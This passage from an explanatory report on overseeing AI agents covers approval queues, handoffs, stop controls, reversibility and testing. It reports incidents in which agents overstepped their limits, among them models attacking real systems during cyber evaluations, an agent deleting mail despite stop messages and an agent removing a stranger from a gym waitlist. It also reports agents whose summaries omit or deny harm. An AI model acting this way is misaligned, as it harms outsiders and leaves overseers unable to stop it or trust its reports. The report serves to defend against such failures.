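She could, in the sense that the queue would not grow for ever, but customers would wait a long time. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than five minutes. When several come together, a queue forms, and a clerk with little spare time takes long to clear it. The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that arrivals are random and independent, that the time each case takes varies widely around its average (following an exponential distribution), and that the clerk handles cases in order. If λ is the number of arrivals an hour and μ the number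 she can resolve, the mean time from arrival to resolution, in hours, is

1 ÷ (μ − λ),

and the share of cases still unresolved after t hours is

e^(−(μ − λ) × t).

With μ at 12 and a deadline of 15 minutes (t = 0.25), the results are as follows.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Mean time to resolution | Cases that outlast 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 37% |
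| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 78% |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 10 an hour raises the workload by a quarter and doubles the mean time. One more arrival an hour doubles it again. At 10 arrivals an hour, a manager who looks only at how busy the clerk is would see a well-used employee, even though most cases miss the deadline.

With 10 arrivals an hour, adding a second clerk to the same queue cuts the mean time from 30 minutes to about six, and the share that misses the deadline from 61% to about 8%. Each clerk is then busy only 42% of the time. The idle time lets them answer quickly, though it looks wasteful on a staffing report. They can fill it with work they can interrupt immediately, such as the ordinary refunds that keep them in practice.

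Real email tends to arrive in bursts, for instance after a faulty batch of lamps, which makes waits longer than in this model. Waits are shorter if the cases are similar. The shop can also reduce λ by asking fewer unnecessary questions. Cutting arrivals from 10 to 8 an hour halves the mean time without extra staff.

### What should happen when nobody answers

With one clerk and 10 arrivals an hour, about 49 of the 80 cases in an eight-hour day pass the 15-minute deadline, so the software's default settles more cases than the clerk does in time. The shop has to choose whether the agent goes ahead or keeps waiting once the deadline passes.

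Suppose each of these cases is a held refund of £200, that 2% of them are mistakes, and that the clerk catches 90% of the mistakes she reviews. Going ahead without her costs the shop, on average,

0.02 × 0.9 × £200 = £3.60

for each refund, or about £175 a day. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because cases that leave the queue at the deadline shorten the wait for the rest. If the agent waits, the shop avoids that loss but keeps customers waiting. In this model, a case that is still open after 15 minutes takes another 30 on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper unless an hour's delay costs the shop more than £7.20 per refund in lost goodwill. A card refund usually takes days to arrive, so few customers would notice the extra half hour.

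The weakness of going ahead by default is worse, because requests go unchecked when the queue is busiest. If a fault makes the agent propose hundreds of wrong refunds, the clerk falls behind and the software pays most of them. Nobody is at work between Friday evening and Monday morning, so an approval gate that defaults to acting provides no check during that time.

Waiting for a reply can do more harm when the agent is already acting. If it is stuck in a loop and refunding an average £100 order every five seconds, it will issue 360 refunds, worth £36,000, in half an hour. The harness should stop the agent first and ask afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same reasoning, since pausing a test loses only some time and computing power, while letting it continue risks breaking into another company's systems.

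Acting without approval is sometimes safer than stopping. If an agent at a bank suspects that a thief is using a customer's card, waiting for approval could let the thief keep spending. Blocking the card at once inconveniences the customer if the agent is wrong, but staff can unblock it. In cases like this, the better default is the one whose mistakes are easier to correct, and the company has to work that out separately for each action.

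If an agent waits by default when nobody answers, its request also needs a second recipient. Otherwise, an unanswered request is in effect refused. The shop could have the harness alert a manager when a refund has been held for more than 15 minutes during working hours. At weekends, the manager could check the held refunds once a day. Checking 20 refunds at a minute each would take 20 minutes, and no customer would have to wait from Friday to Monday for an answer.

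## Handing work over between agents, people and organisations

A clerk who answers an escalation quickly can still get it wrong if she doesn't know what the agent has already done. Whoever takes over unfinished work needs to know its goal, the limits that still apply, the actions already taken, the current state of the work, the open questions and who is now responsible. When an agent stops, most of this information is in its context, and the clerk starts with none of it. As Bainbridge found with plant operators, someone who has only been supervising is likely to have trouble working out what is missing.

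### A refund paid twice

Suppose a customer buys two dining chairs at £90 each in one order, and one arrives with a split leg. On Tuesday afternoon, the furniture shop's agent refunds £90 and tells her by email. The next morning, she writes that no money has arrived and she will dispute the payment with her bank. Card refunds usually take days, but the agent can't see her bank account, so it refers the dispute to the clerk. In its note, the agent writes that the customer received a damaged chair, has not received her £90 refund and is upset, and it asks the clerk to resolve the matter.

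Everything in the note is true. The clerk looks at the photograph, agrees that the chair is broken and refunds £90 from the payment company's dashboard. The company accepts the refund because £90 of the £180 order is still refundable. By the following week, the customer has the full £180 back and one undamaged chair, and the shop has lost £90.

None of the safeguards described so far would catch this. Both refunds went to the right customer for the right order. The £100 limit applies to the agent's credential, and the clerk used her own. The payment company would have rejected the second refund if the customer had bought only one chair, so the shop could use notes like this for months before one cost it money.

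| What the handoff must carry | The bad note | A good record |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Resolve" the complaint | Find out where the refund for one chair is, and answer the customer |
| Limits still in force | Missing | The shop owes £90 for this chair, and a further refund on the order needs a manager |
| Actions already taken | Missing | £90 refunded on Tuesday at 16:10, with the payment company's reference; email sent at 16:11 |
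| Present state | The refund has not arrived | The payment company has accepted the refund, and £90 of the £180 order is still refundable |
| Open questions | Missing | Has the customer's bank received the money? |
| Who is responsible | Missing | The clerk on duty, from 09:20 on Wednesday |

With the good record, the clerk would send the customer the payment reference, explain the delay and pay nothing.

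Responsibility for a case has to pass from the agent to the clerk in a single step. Otherwise, both may reply and give the customer different answers, or each may leave the reply to the other and the customer hears nothing. The harness can prevent this by withdrawing the agent's permission to make payments or write on the case at the moment the clerk accepts it. Until then, the agent can still answer the customer, but the harness should block further refunds.

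### Returning a case to the agent

People also hand work back to agents, and the harness doesn't log what they do elsewhere. Suppose the clerk agrees by phone to replace a cracked £70 mirror, then returns the case to the agent to arrange delivery. The agent's context contains the complaint, the photograph and a policy that allows a refund, but no record of the call. When the customer asks when she will get it, the agent takes "it" to mean the money and refunds £70, so the shop bears the cost of both a refund and a replacement.

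The clerk therefore has to record what she decided, what the agent should do next and what it must not do. The harness should enforce the prohibition by blocking refunds for that order. If the prohibition is only in the conversation, it can be lost when the harness shortens the history, as an OpenClaw user's instruction was. The agent should also look up the order and payment again, because its copy dates from before the clerk took over.

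This record takes time to write. The clerk in the previous section resolved a case every five minutes, or 12 an hour. An extra minute on each case would reduce that to 10 an hour. With eight cases arriving an hour, the mean time to resolution in the same queueing model would rise from 15 minutes to 30. The harness should fill in all the information it already has, so that the clerk only has to enter the decision.

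### Why the agent's summary is not enough

Having the agent summarise its work is the easiest way to produce a handoff, but agents' final messages often omit or deny harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that this happened in 57% of harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 37% with GPT-5.6-luna.

An agent can leave harm out of a summary without intending to mislead. It may correctly report that a test suite passed without knowing that the tests emptied a live table. Asking for a franker summary would not help much in such a case.

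Instructions can help when an agent runs into a problem but doesn't mention it. OpenAI (November 2026) found in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. The shop should add a similar instruction, but a clerk reading a summary still won't be able to tell whether the agent left something out.

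### Building the record from logs

The harness can assemble most of a handoff without relying on the model to remember or truthfully report what it did. It selects from the log every call that changed something since the case opened. If about 97% of calls only read data, as with the Amazon team's fault-diagnosing agent, the record of a 300-call session would list only about nine.

The harness then marks each of these calls as successful, failed or unknown. A refund's outcome is unknown if the connection drops before the payment company replies, because the refund may already have gone through. If the harness marks it as failed, someone may issue it again.

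Next, the harness queries the other systems for their current state, because a log shows only the agent's requests and the responses it received. Wang, Alam and colleagues' software inspected the files, database rows, payment ledger, sent mail and network log after each session. For the chairs, one query to the payment company would show that the shop had already refunded £90. If the harness puts that figure beside the refund button, the clerk will see it even without reading the rest of the record.

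Finally, the harness copies the limits and approvals from its own settings, and lists the errors and refused calls. A missing file then appears in the record whether or not the agent mentions it. The model still has to write the goal and the open questions, since those depend on understanding the customer's messages. The harness should label this part as the agent's account and place it below the facts from the logs.

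### When one agent passes work to another

The shop might divide the job between two agents, one to read complaints and one to send refunds. This keeps the payment key away from the agent that reads strangers' emails, but it adds a handoff to every refund.

A Berkeley-led study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), gave the field an early classification of such failures. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the study analysed records of agents working together and distinguished 14 failure modes in three groups:

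- Specification and system design, as when nobody has told the refund agent about the 30-day limit.
- Misalignment between agents, as when the complaints agent knows which chair broke but does not pass that on.
- Verification and termination, as when the refund agent closes a case without checking that the payment went through.

These groups make a good checklist for coordination, but they leave out much of what developers report. Li and colleagues compared the 14 modes with their own, broader classification and found that 63% of their 1,196 GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. They also examined 50 of the failures individually and judged that the modes could not describe 39 of them. The comparison favours the researchers' own classification, and their GitHub searches ended in August 2025. Still, the result fits their finding that failures on GitHub cluster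 in tools and infrastructure.

An agent that hands over work after a failed call should include the original error. An agent may repeat a failing call because it ignores the error message or because the outside service has changed. If a complaints agent passes a case to a refund agent and reports only that a lookup failed, the refund agent can't tell which happened.

An agent that receives the whole history of a failed run cannot reliably work out what went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models diagnose a failed run from its record. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, identified the type of failure with 18.15% accuracy. Their tool, AgentScope, turns the record into structured steps, each with its purpose, action and result, and then checks them for specific kinds of error. It located the faulty step with 25% to 78% accuracy in runs from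 automatically generated agent systems and 22% to 34% in runs from hand-built ones. The GPT-5.1 figure comes from faults the researchers inserted, and newer models may do better. On this evidence, though, the sender should state explicitly what failed.

Current models still repeat many reported multi-agent failures. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, seven of the nine multi-agent replications gave statistically significant support for the reported cause, compared with 32 of all 108 replications. Four replications, three of them multi-agent, contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that the original reports lacked. When the researchers removed it, harm was about as frequent (27 of 57 sessions, compared with 27 of 59 with the sentence included). Nine replications are too few to show that multi-agent systems are generally more dangerous.

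Agents can also ask for help in places no one checks. In the message-board experiment, no agent that held a key ever opened the board. A harness can avoid this by treating a transfer as incomplete until the receiving agent accepts it, and by sending it to a person if the agent doesn't accept in time.

For the shop's two agents, the harness should pass the order number, item, amount and earlier refunds in fixed fields copied from the original records. An order number with transposed digits would still get through if the refund agent had nothing to compare it with. Showing that agent the customer's email would expose it to text from strangers, which splitting the work between two agents was meant to prevent. Ordinary code can instead compare the order number in the email with the one passed to the refund agent.

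### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Each organisation in a joint project controls only part of the system, so a false assumption about the rest can go unnoticed. Anthropic tests its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, and outside firms build some of the tests. In one kind of test, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment built by one partner, Irregular, had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

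On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three resulting incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

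The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found all three by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

Routine spot checks would probably have missed the incidents too, because they occurred in only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the logs of such tests are full of attacks, and that the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Checking the internet connection before the first run would have been much easier. Anthropic accepts that such careful checks would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed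 the logs more thoroughly.

The first review was also incomplete because it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, the outside research group. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

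### Relying on what the models said

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

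Further experiments cast doubt on the models' statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same tool outputs without the earlier context. Adding clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes they would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

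The model's explanations could mislead a reviewer as well. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, tool calls and results. In the research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor detected the harm only through the model's own description of it. A reviewer should therefore examine the actions alone first and then read the agent's explanation, since either may contain something the other lacks.

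### Who was supposed to check

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which its engineers chose a company name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Irregular also says that the model received the internal addresses of its target, whereas Anthropic says that none of its prompts defined which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because a model can be given addresses to start from without being told to stay within them.

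The reason for the open connection is less clear. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If somebody forgot a setting, a checklist at Irregular would have caught it. But Irregular considers internet access essential for some realistic tests. If the companies never agreed whether these tests needed it, each could have completed its own checklist and still left the connection open.

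Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| Matter to settle | At the time of the incidents | What Anthropic now asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Both companies relied mainly on the environment's configuration | The partner verifies it before every evaluation |
| Limits on the model | The prompt said there was no internet access | The prompt lists targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
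| A task the model can finish | Some runs could not reach their intended target | The partner confirms beforehand that a solution exists |
| Supervision | Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | A live monitor alerts a person and ends a run that goes out of scope |

Anthropic also asks partners to write limits as instructions. "You do not have internet access" can be false if a setting is wrong, and a model that finds a connection may then treat it as part of the exercise. "You should not access the internet" applies whatever the settings are. The shop's clerk should likewise write "do not refund this order" rather than "refunds are off for this order".

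Anthropic's experiments give some support to this advice, as Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5's persistence suggests that written limits would not be enough for every model, so the partner still has to close the connection. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Irregular also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

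### Who tells whom

The same fault affected other Irregular customers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of one issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July and Google in mid-September. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected.

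Irregular says it timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. That respected its clients, but it left outsiders to interpret four announcements as four separate losses of control, when all four stemmed from one supplier's environment. OpenAI has since promised clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents in tests run by partners. A contract for such work should state who must notify whom, how soon, and who may inform the public. Irregular also wants the parties to agree in advance on terms for sharing transcripts, because investigators need the transcripts immediately after an incident.

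Responsibility can also lapse within one organisation, and outsiders may be affected. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. Neely's summary of Trajectory's own report includes a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

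Epoch AI has proposed that testers obtain consent beforehand, monitor actively during a test and report fully afterwards. Active monitoring has to continue when one person is absent, so a handoff record should name both the person responsible and a deputy, and the harness should pause the agent if neither is available.

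## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Naming the person responsible for an agent achieves little if that person can't stop it. Controlling an agent requires three separate abilities: limiting what it can do before it runs, halting it while it runs, and reversing its effects afterwards. The furniture shop's £100 cap, for example, limits the refund agent but doesn't halt it if it is already paying the wrong people, and neither the cap nor a halt recovers money already paid out.

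Three of the failure modes that Wang, Zhu and colleagues derived from 695 incidents match these abilities. A fourth covers cases where people could see the problem but had no chance to act in time.

| What people lacked | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| A chance to step in before the action took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
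| A stop or handoff that worked | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| A way to repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These counts are not failure rates, but high-autonomy incidents make up about a third of the collection and 90% of the second row. An agent that waits for a person at every step usually leaves time to object. One of the row's six other incidents involved an Apple phone feature that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final. The feature sent its summary to users as soon as it had written it.

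Besides speed, missing approval steps and late logging also left people no chance to step in. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent built on OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what happened. She asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This workflow had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation history, which is called compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction when this happened.

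Yue's chat screenshot shows the agent running one command after another to move old mail to the trash. At 6:00 pm, she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. A model keeps no memory between calls, so such a promise has no effect unless the harness saves it.

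Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then. "Irreversibly" may be too strong, because the commands in the screenshot send messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Yue's messages did not stop the agent, whether or not she recovered her mail.

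### Why a stop message in the chat can fail

The lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages. A chat message can reach the model too late, or the model can receive it and still continue.

Harnesses differ in when they deliver a message. In two of the settings OpenClaw's documentation describes, a new message waits until the agent's current run has ended. A third delivers the message during the run but does not interrupt a tool call already under way. If one call contains a loop that trashes a thousand emails, the message reaches the model only after the loop finishes. A fourth setting aborts the run when a message arrives. Yue's posts do not mention which setting her agent used, but one of the commands in her screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

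Users of Replit's agent can similarly send a message into the current turn or hold it for the next one, as Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* explains. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a separate Stop control for interrupting the work. If someone types "stop" into the queue instead, the message waits behind any others already there.

A harness can also detect stop phrases and end the run without involving the model. OpenClaw already had a list of these phrases, and OpenClaw (2026) extended it within about two days of Yue's post. The new list included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of her three messages. "Stop don't do anything" would probably still have failed, because the filter matches a phrase only when it stands alone. People in a hurry won't remember the approved wording, so a list of phrases is useful alongside a stop button but is a poor replacement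 for one.

### What a stop outside the model has to do

A stop outside the model works even if the agent doesn't read or obey instructions. Yue used this kind of stop. Ending the process prevents further decisions, but it doesn't cancel a request that another system has already accepted. If the shop's harness has just sent a refund request to the payment company, killing the harness a second later doesn't cancel the refund, and the harness misses the company's reply.

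Revoking an agent's credentials works even when nobody can find the agent's process, but it takes effect at once only if the system the agent calls checks the credential on every call. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) that some systems check permissions only at startup and then rely on an outdated approval. A shop whose agent uses a payment key, for example, should find out how long the key keeps working after it is revoked.

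Somebody must also cancel any actions the agent has left in a queue, such as scheduled emails and automatic retries. Otherwise another program may carry them out after the agent has stopped.

Whoever stops an agent also needs to stop any subordinate agents it started to handle parts of its task, and any that those started in turn. Claude Code allows chains of these agents up to five levels deep. OpenClaw has the same default depth and runs up to eight subordinates at once. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the agent's current work, its queue and its active subordinates, and reports how many subordinates it failed to stop. But if a program sends the ordinary abort request without naming a particular run, the subordinates keep working. Someone who knows only that the main agent has stopped may not realise that parts of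 the job are continuing.

Restarting the software can also undo a stop. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes interrupted subordinate agents, including some that were running when a person killed the process, as Yue did. It does not resume agents that were explicitly stopped. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a forced stop that ends the running copy of a subordinate agent, but the agent starts again the next time another program calls it. Anyone who has to kill the process should cancel the unfinished tasks before restarting the machine.

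The shop could put all of this behind one button that the clerk can press from a phone. The button should revoke the payment key first, because refunds are the most expensive thing to leave running. Stopping the agent will leave some cases half finished, such as a refund sent without an email to the customer, and the clerk will have to work through them using the log.

This makes people reluctant to press the button, so a milder control helps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that users could usually only leave a feature fully running or switch it off entirely. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, for example, the company disabled the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that automatically reduces an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At the shop, such software could stop the agent from sending refunds but still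 let it look up orders and draft replies.

### Two hundred deletions in 100 seconds

Suppose the shop asks its agent to clear old newsletters out of the support mailbox, and the agent starts deleting customers' complaints. In this invented case, it deletes two messages a second, and the clerk needs 100 seconds to notice, reach the control and make the stop take effect. If r is the rate and t is the delay, the loss is

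r × t = 2 × 100 = 200 messages.

| Control | Messages deleted | Messages lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 100 seconds | 200 | 200 |
| Stop after 50 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| At most one deletion every five seconds | 20 | 20 |
| Pause after every 20 deletions until a person agrees | 20 | 20 |
| Seven-day holding period | 200 | None, if somebody notices within a week |
| Pause after every 20, with the holding period | 20 | None, if somebody notices within a week |

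If the clerk is twice as fast, the agent still deletes 100 messages. The pause after 20 deletions takes effect in ten seconds, before she has noticed anything, and the loss stays at 20 however slow she is. The slower deletion rate also keeps the loss to 20 if she arrives within 100 seconds, but if she is out for an hour, the agent deletes 720 messages. With the pause, the agent can delete another 20 each time she agrees out of habit to let it continue.

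The holding period lets the clerk restore all 200 messages, which takes her about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. If the agent also pauses after 20 messages, she has only those to restore, which takes just over three minutes.

A limit like this has to count affected messages rather than calls, because a single command can empty a folder, just as one request erased PocketOS's database. Reacting faster makes no difference when one call causes the whole loss.

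### Actions that remove the way back

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that nobody can make an action reversible after it has run, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. When a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity wanted to clear one project's cache of temporary files, the agent deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A harness that allowed deletion only through the recycle bin might have let the user restore them.

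In another case, an agent could remove someone from a waiting list but could not put them back. Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, used an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place, so Andrew was now third (ABC News, quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI Genie in the Wild*). When he asked it to reverse the change, it answered "I can't add them back", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the events to 30 April 2026 and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

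This account comes from Andrew and his agent's messages, and the developer of the booking software did not respond to a request for comment. The agent may have been wrong when it said it couldn't restore the place. After the SaaStr deletion, Replit's agent told the founder that a restore was impossible. Replit later attributed this to a hallucination, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026), and made the agent consult its documentation before answering. The gym's staff might have been able to put the person back by hand. Andrew had his agent report the flaw to the software provider, but the person who lost the place never learned why, according to TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

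Before giving an agent any operation that removes or changes something, the shop should therefore find the operation that reverses it and decide who may use it.

### Four methods of reversal

Delayed deletion hides an item at first and erases it later. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before then, and it doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces every customer's phone number with the same wrong one, it hasn't deleted any records, so delayed deletion doesn't save the old numbers.

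Versioned storage handles that case by saving each change as a new version and keeping the old one. The shop can restore one customer's number without changing anything else. Old versions take up space, and the protection disappears if the agent's credential also lets it erase them or turn versioning off.

A separate backup is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* shows why separation matters, reporting that PocketOS's backups sat on the same volume as its live data. Even a separate backup lacks anything recorded after it was made. A shop that takes 800 orders a day and backs up its database each night could lose nearly 800 orders by restoring the backup late the next evening. If nobody notices the damage for a week, the shop has to choose between losing a week of genuine orders and repairing the bad records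 one at a time from the log.

Sometimes the shop can't restore the earlier state but can offset the action with a new one, called a compensating transaction. If the agent cancels the wrong order, the shop places it again, and both entries remain in the records. For a task with several steps, programmers write an offsetting step for each one in advance, and if the task fails partway, the software runs those steps in reverse order. If the agent cancelled a sofa delivery and then refunded the customer by mistake, the shop would first recover the money and then book the delivery again. The shop can book a van itself, but the customer has to agree to pay again, and someone else may have bought the sofa.

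### When nothing can reverse the effect

A company often can't get outsiders to help undo what its agent did. IT Brew quotes a warning that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. Restoring Boyd's phone from a backup could not undo the messages people had read. Backups also can't make leaked customer records private again, or recover the hours that technicians spent on journeys one telecommunications firm's agent ordered in error. The shop has to limit such effects beforehand, for example by setting a maximum number of emails an hour.

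Money can make up for some of the harm. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They also note that Replit's chief executive promised the SaaStr founder a refund only out of goodwill. Under their proposed insurance, the provider puts down a deposit to back specific promises, such as a maximum number of actions, and the user automatically receives a fixed sum if the log proves that the agent broke one.

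The provider pays a fixed sum for each broken promise, at most once per session, so if an agent had a limit of 20 deletions, its provider would pay the same for 21 deletions as for 200. Only someone who took part in the session and registered beforehand can claim, so the person who lost the gym place would receive nothing.

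## Testing the design before launch and investigating a failure afterwards

The furniture shop now has caps, a stop button and backups, but it has not yet tested them. A model's safety score will not show whether they work, because benchmarks usually fix the person's role and grade the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose a test that varies only the deployment. For each failure, testers would ask whether the user could have seen it, stopped it and undone it, and who else it harmed.

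### Building the test

A test needs a hazard that could arise in ordinary work. Stripe's demonstration agent suggests one, because it refunds a customer's most recent payment, which may not be the one the customer is writing about. Suppose a customer bought a lamp for £46 and a rug for £85 a week later, then emails to say that the lamp is cracked and gives the lamp's order number. The test copy of the payment system holds both payments. The matched control uses the same copy without the rug payment, and the same email, prompt and tools.

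The control is useful even though none of its runs can end in a refund for the rug. It exposes two faults in the test itself: a checking program that reports harm where there is none, and a task that the agent can't finish even without the hazard.

Before running a model, Wang, Alam and colleagues test their replications with two simple scripts. In the shop example, a reckless script would refund the latest payment, and the checking program should report harm in the copy with the rug but not in the control. A careful script would refund the lamp, and the program should report no harm in either. The researchers also avoid hints, for example by never naming a tool after the failure, because a name like "delete_prod_db" would reveal what they were testing.

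After each run, the program checks the payment ledger and the sent mail to decide whether harm occurred. It ignores the agent's closing message because agents often don't mention harm there. The shop then repeats the test under each deployment it is considering. In these invented results, the model and the email are the same across deployments.

| Deployment | Rug refunded, out of 30 runs | Lamp refunded correctly |
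|---|---|---|
| The agent pays directly, up to £100 | 6 | 24 |
| The refund tool pays only on the order the customer named | 0 | 27 |
| A clerk approves every refund | 1 | 28 |

The last column is needed because an agent that refunded nobody would cause no harm. To compare the rows, the shop can use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two deployments were equally risky. For six wrong refunds against none, that probability is about 1%, so the restricted tool is very likely safer than direct payment. For six against one, it is about 5%, so the evidence that the clerk is safer than direct payment is weaker. Thirty runs are too few to show whether the clerk or the restricted tool is better. The test also needs a real clerk with a normal queue, because a simulated approver doesn't get tired.

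A test that uses one hazard checks for one weakness, and published test sets can be narrow. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases, and found that an attacker's planted instruction triggers every case. They argue that covering failures without an attacker requires varying the workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the recovery. The shop could send the agent 200 complaints about one faulty batch, or an order that staff have already partly refunded. It could also let the payment key expire mid-task, or drop the payment company's reply after the money has been sent.

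### How much a clean result proves

If the agent causes no harm in n runs, its true rate of harm could still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, contains every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p. When the observed share is zero, the condition is

p ≤ z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives n × p ≤ z² × (1 − p), so the largest rate in the interval is

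z² ÷ (n + z²).

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84.

| Runs without harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance that an agent failing 10% of the time would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 73% |
| 15 | 20% | 21% |
| 30 | 11% | 4% |
| 380 | 1% | Practically none |

These rates apply only to requests that contain the hazard. If that is one request in 500 and the agent handles 40 requests a day, it encounters the hazard about once every 12 or 13 days. After 30 clean runs, the shop still can't rule out a wrong refund about every 110 days. After 380 clean runs, it can't rule out one about every 1,250 days. Both intervals depend on the guess of one in 500, and neither covers hazards that nobody tested.

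Small samples also mislead in the other direction. When Wang, Alam and colleagues reran some replications with GPT-5.6-luna, one that had caused harm in all three of its first runs did so in 20 of 30. Another had caused harm in one of its first three runs and did so in 12 of 30.

Model charges give little reason to stop testing early. Running the whole ROGUE-AI set of roughly 1,300 sessions on one model cost between $0.54, for GPT-5.6-luna, and $47, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the higher price, 380 runs of one test would cost about $14. Longer tasks would cost more, and somebody still has to build a realistic copy of the shop's systems. Once that copy exists, the shop can cheaply rerun the tests whenever the model or the harness changes.

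### What a simulation leaves out

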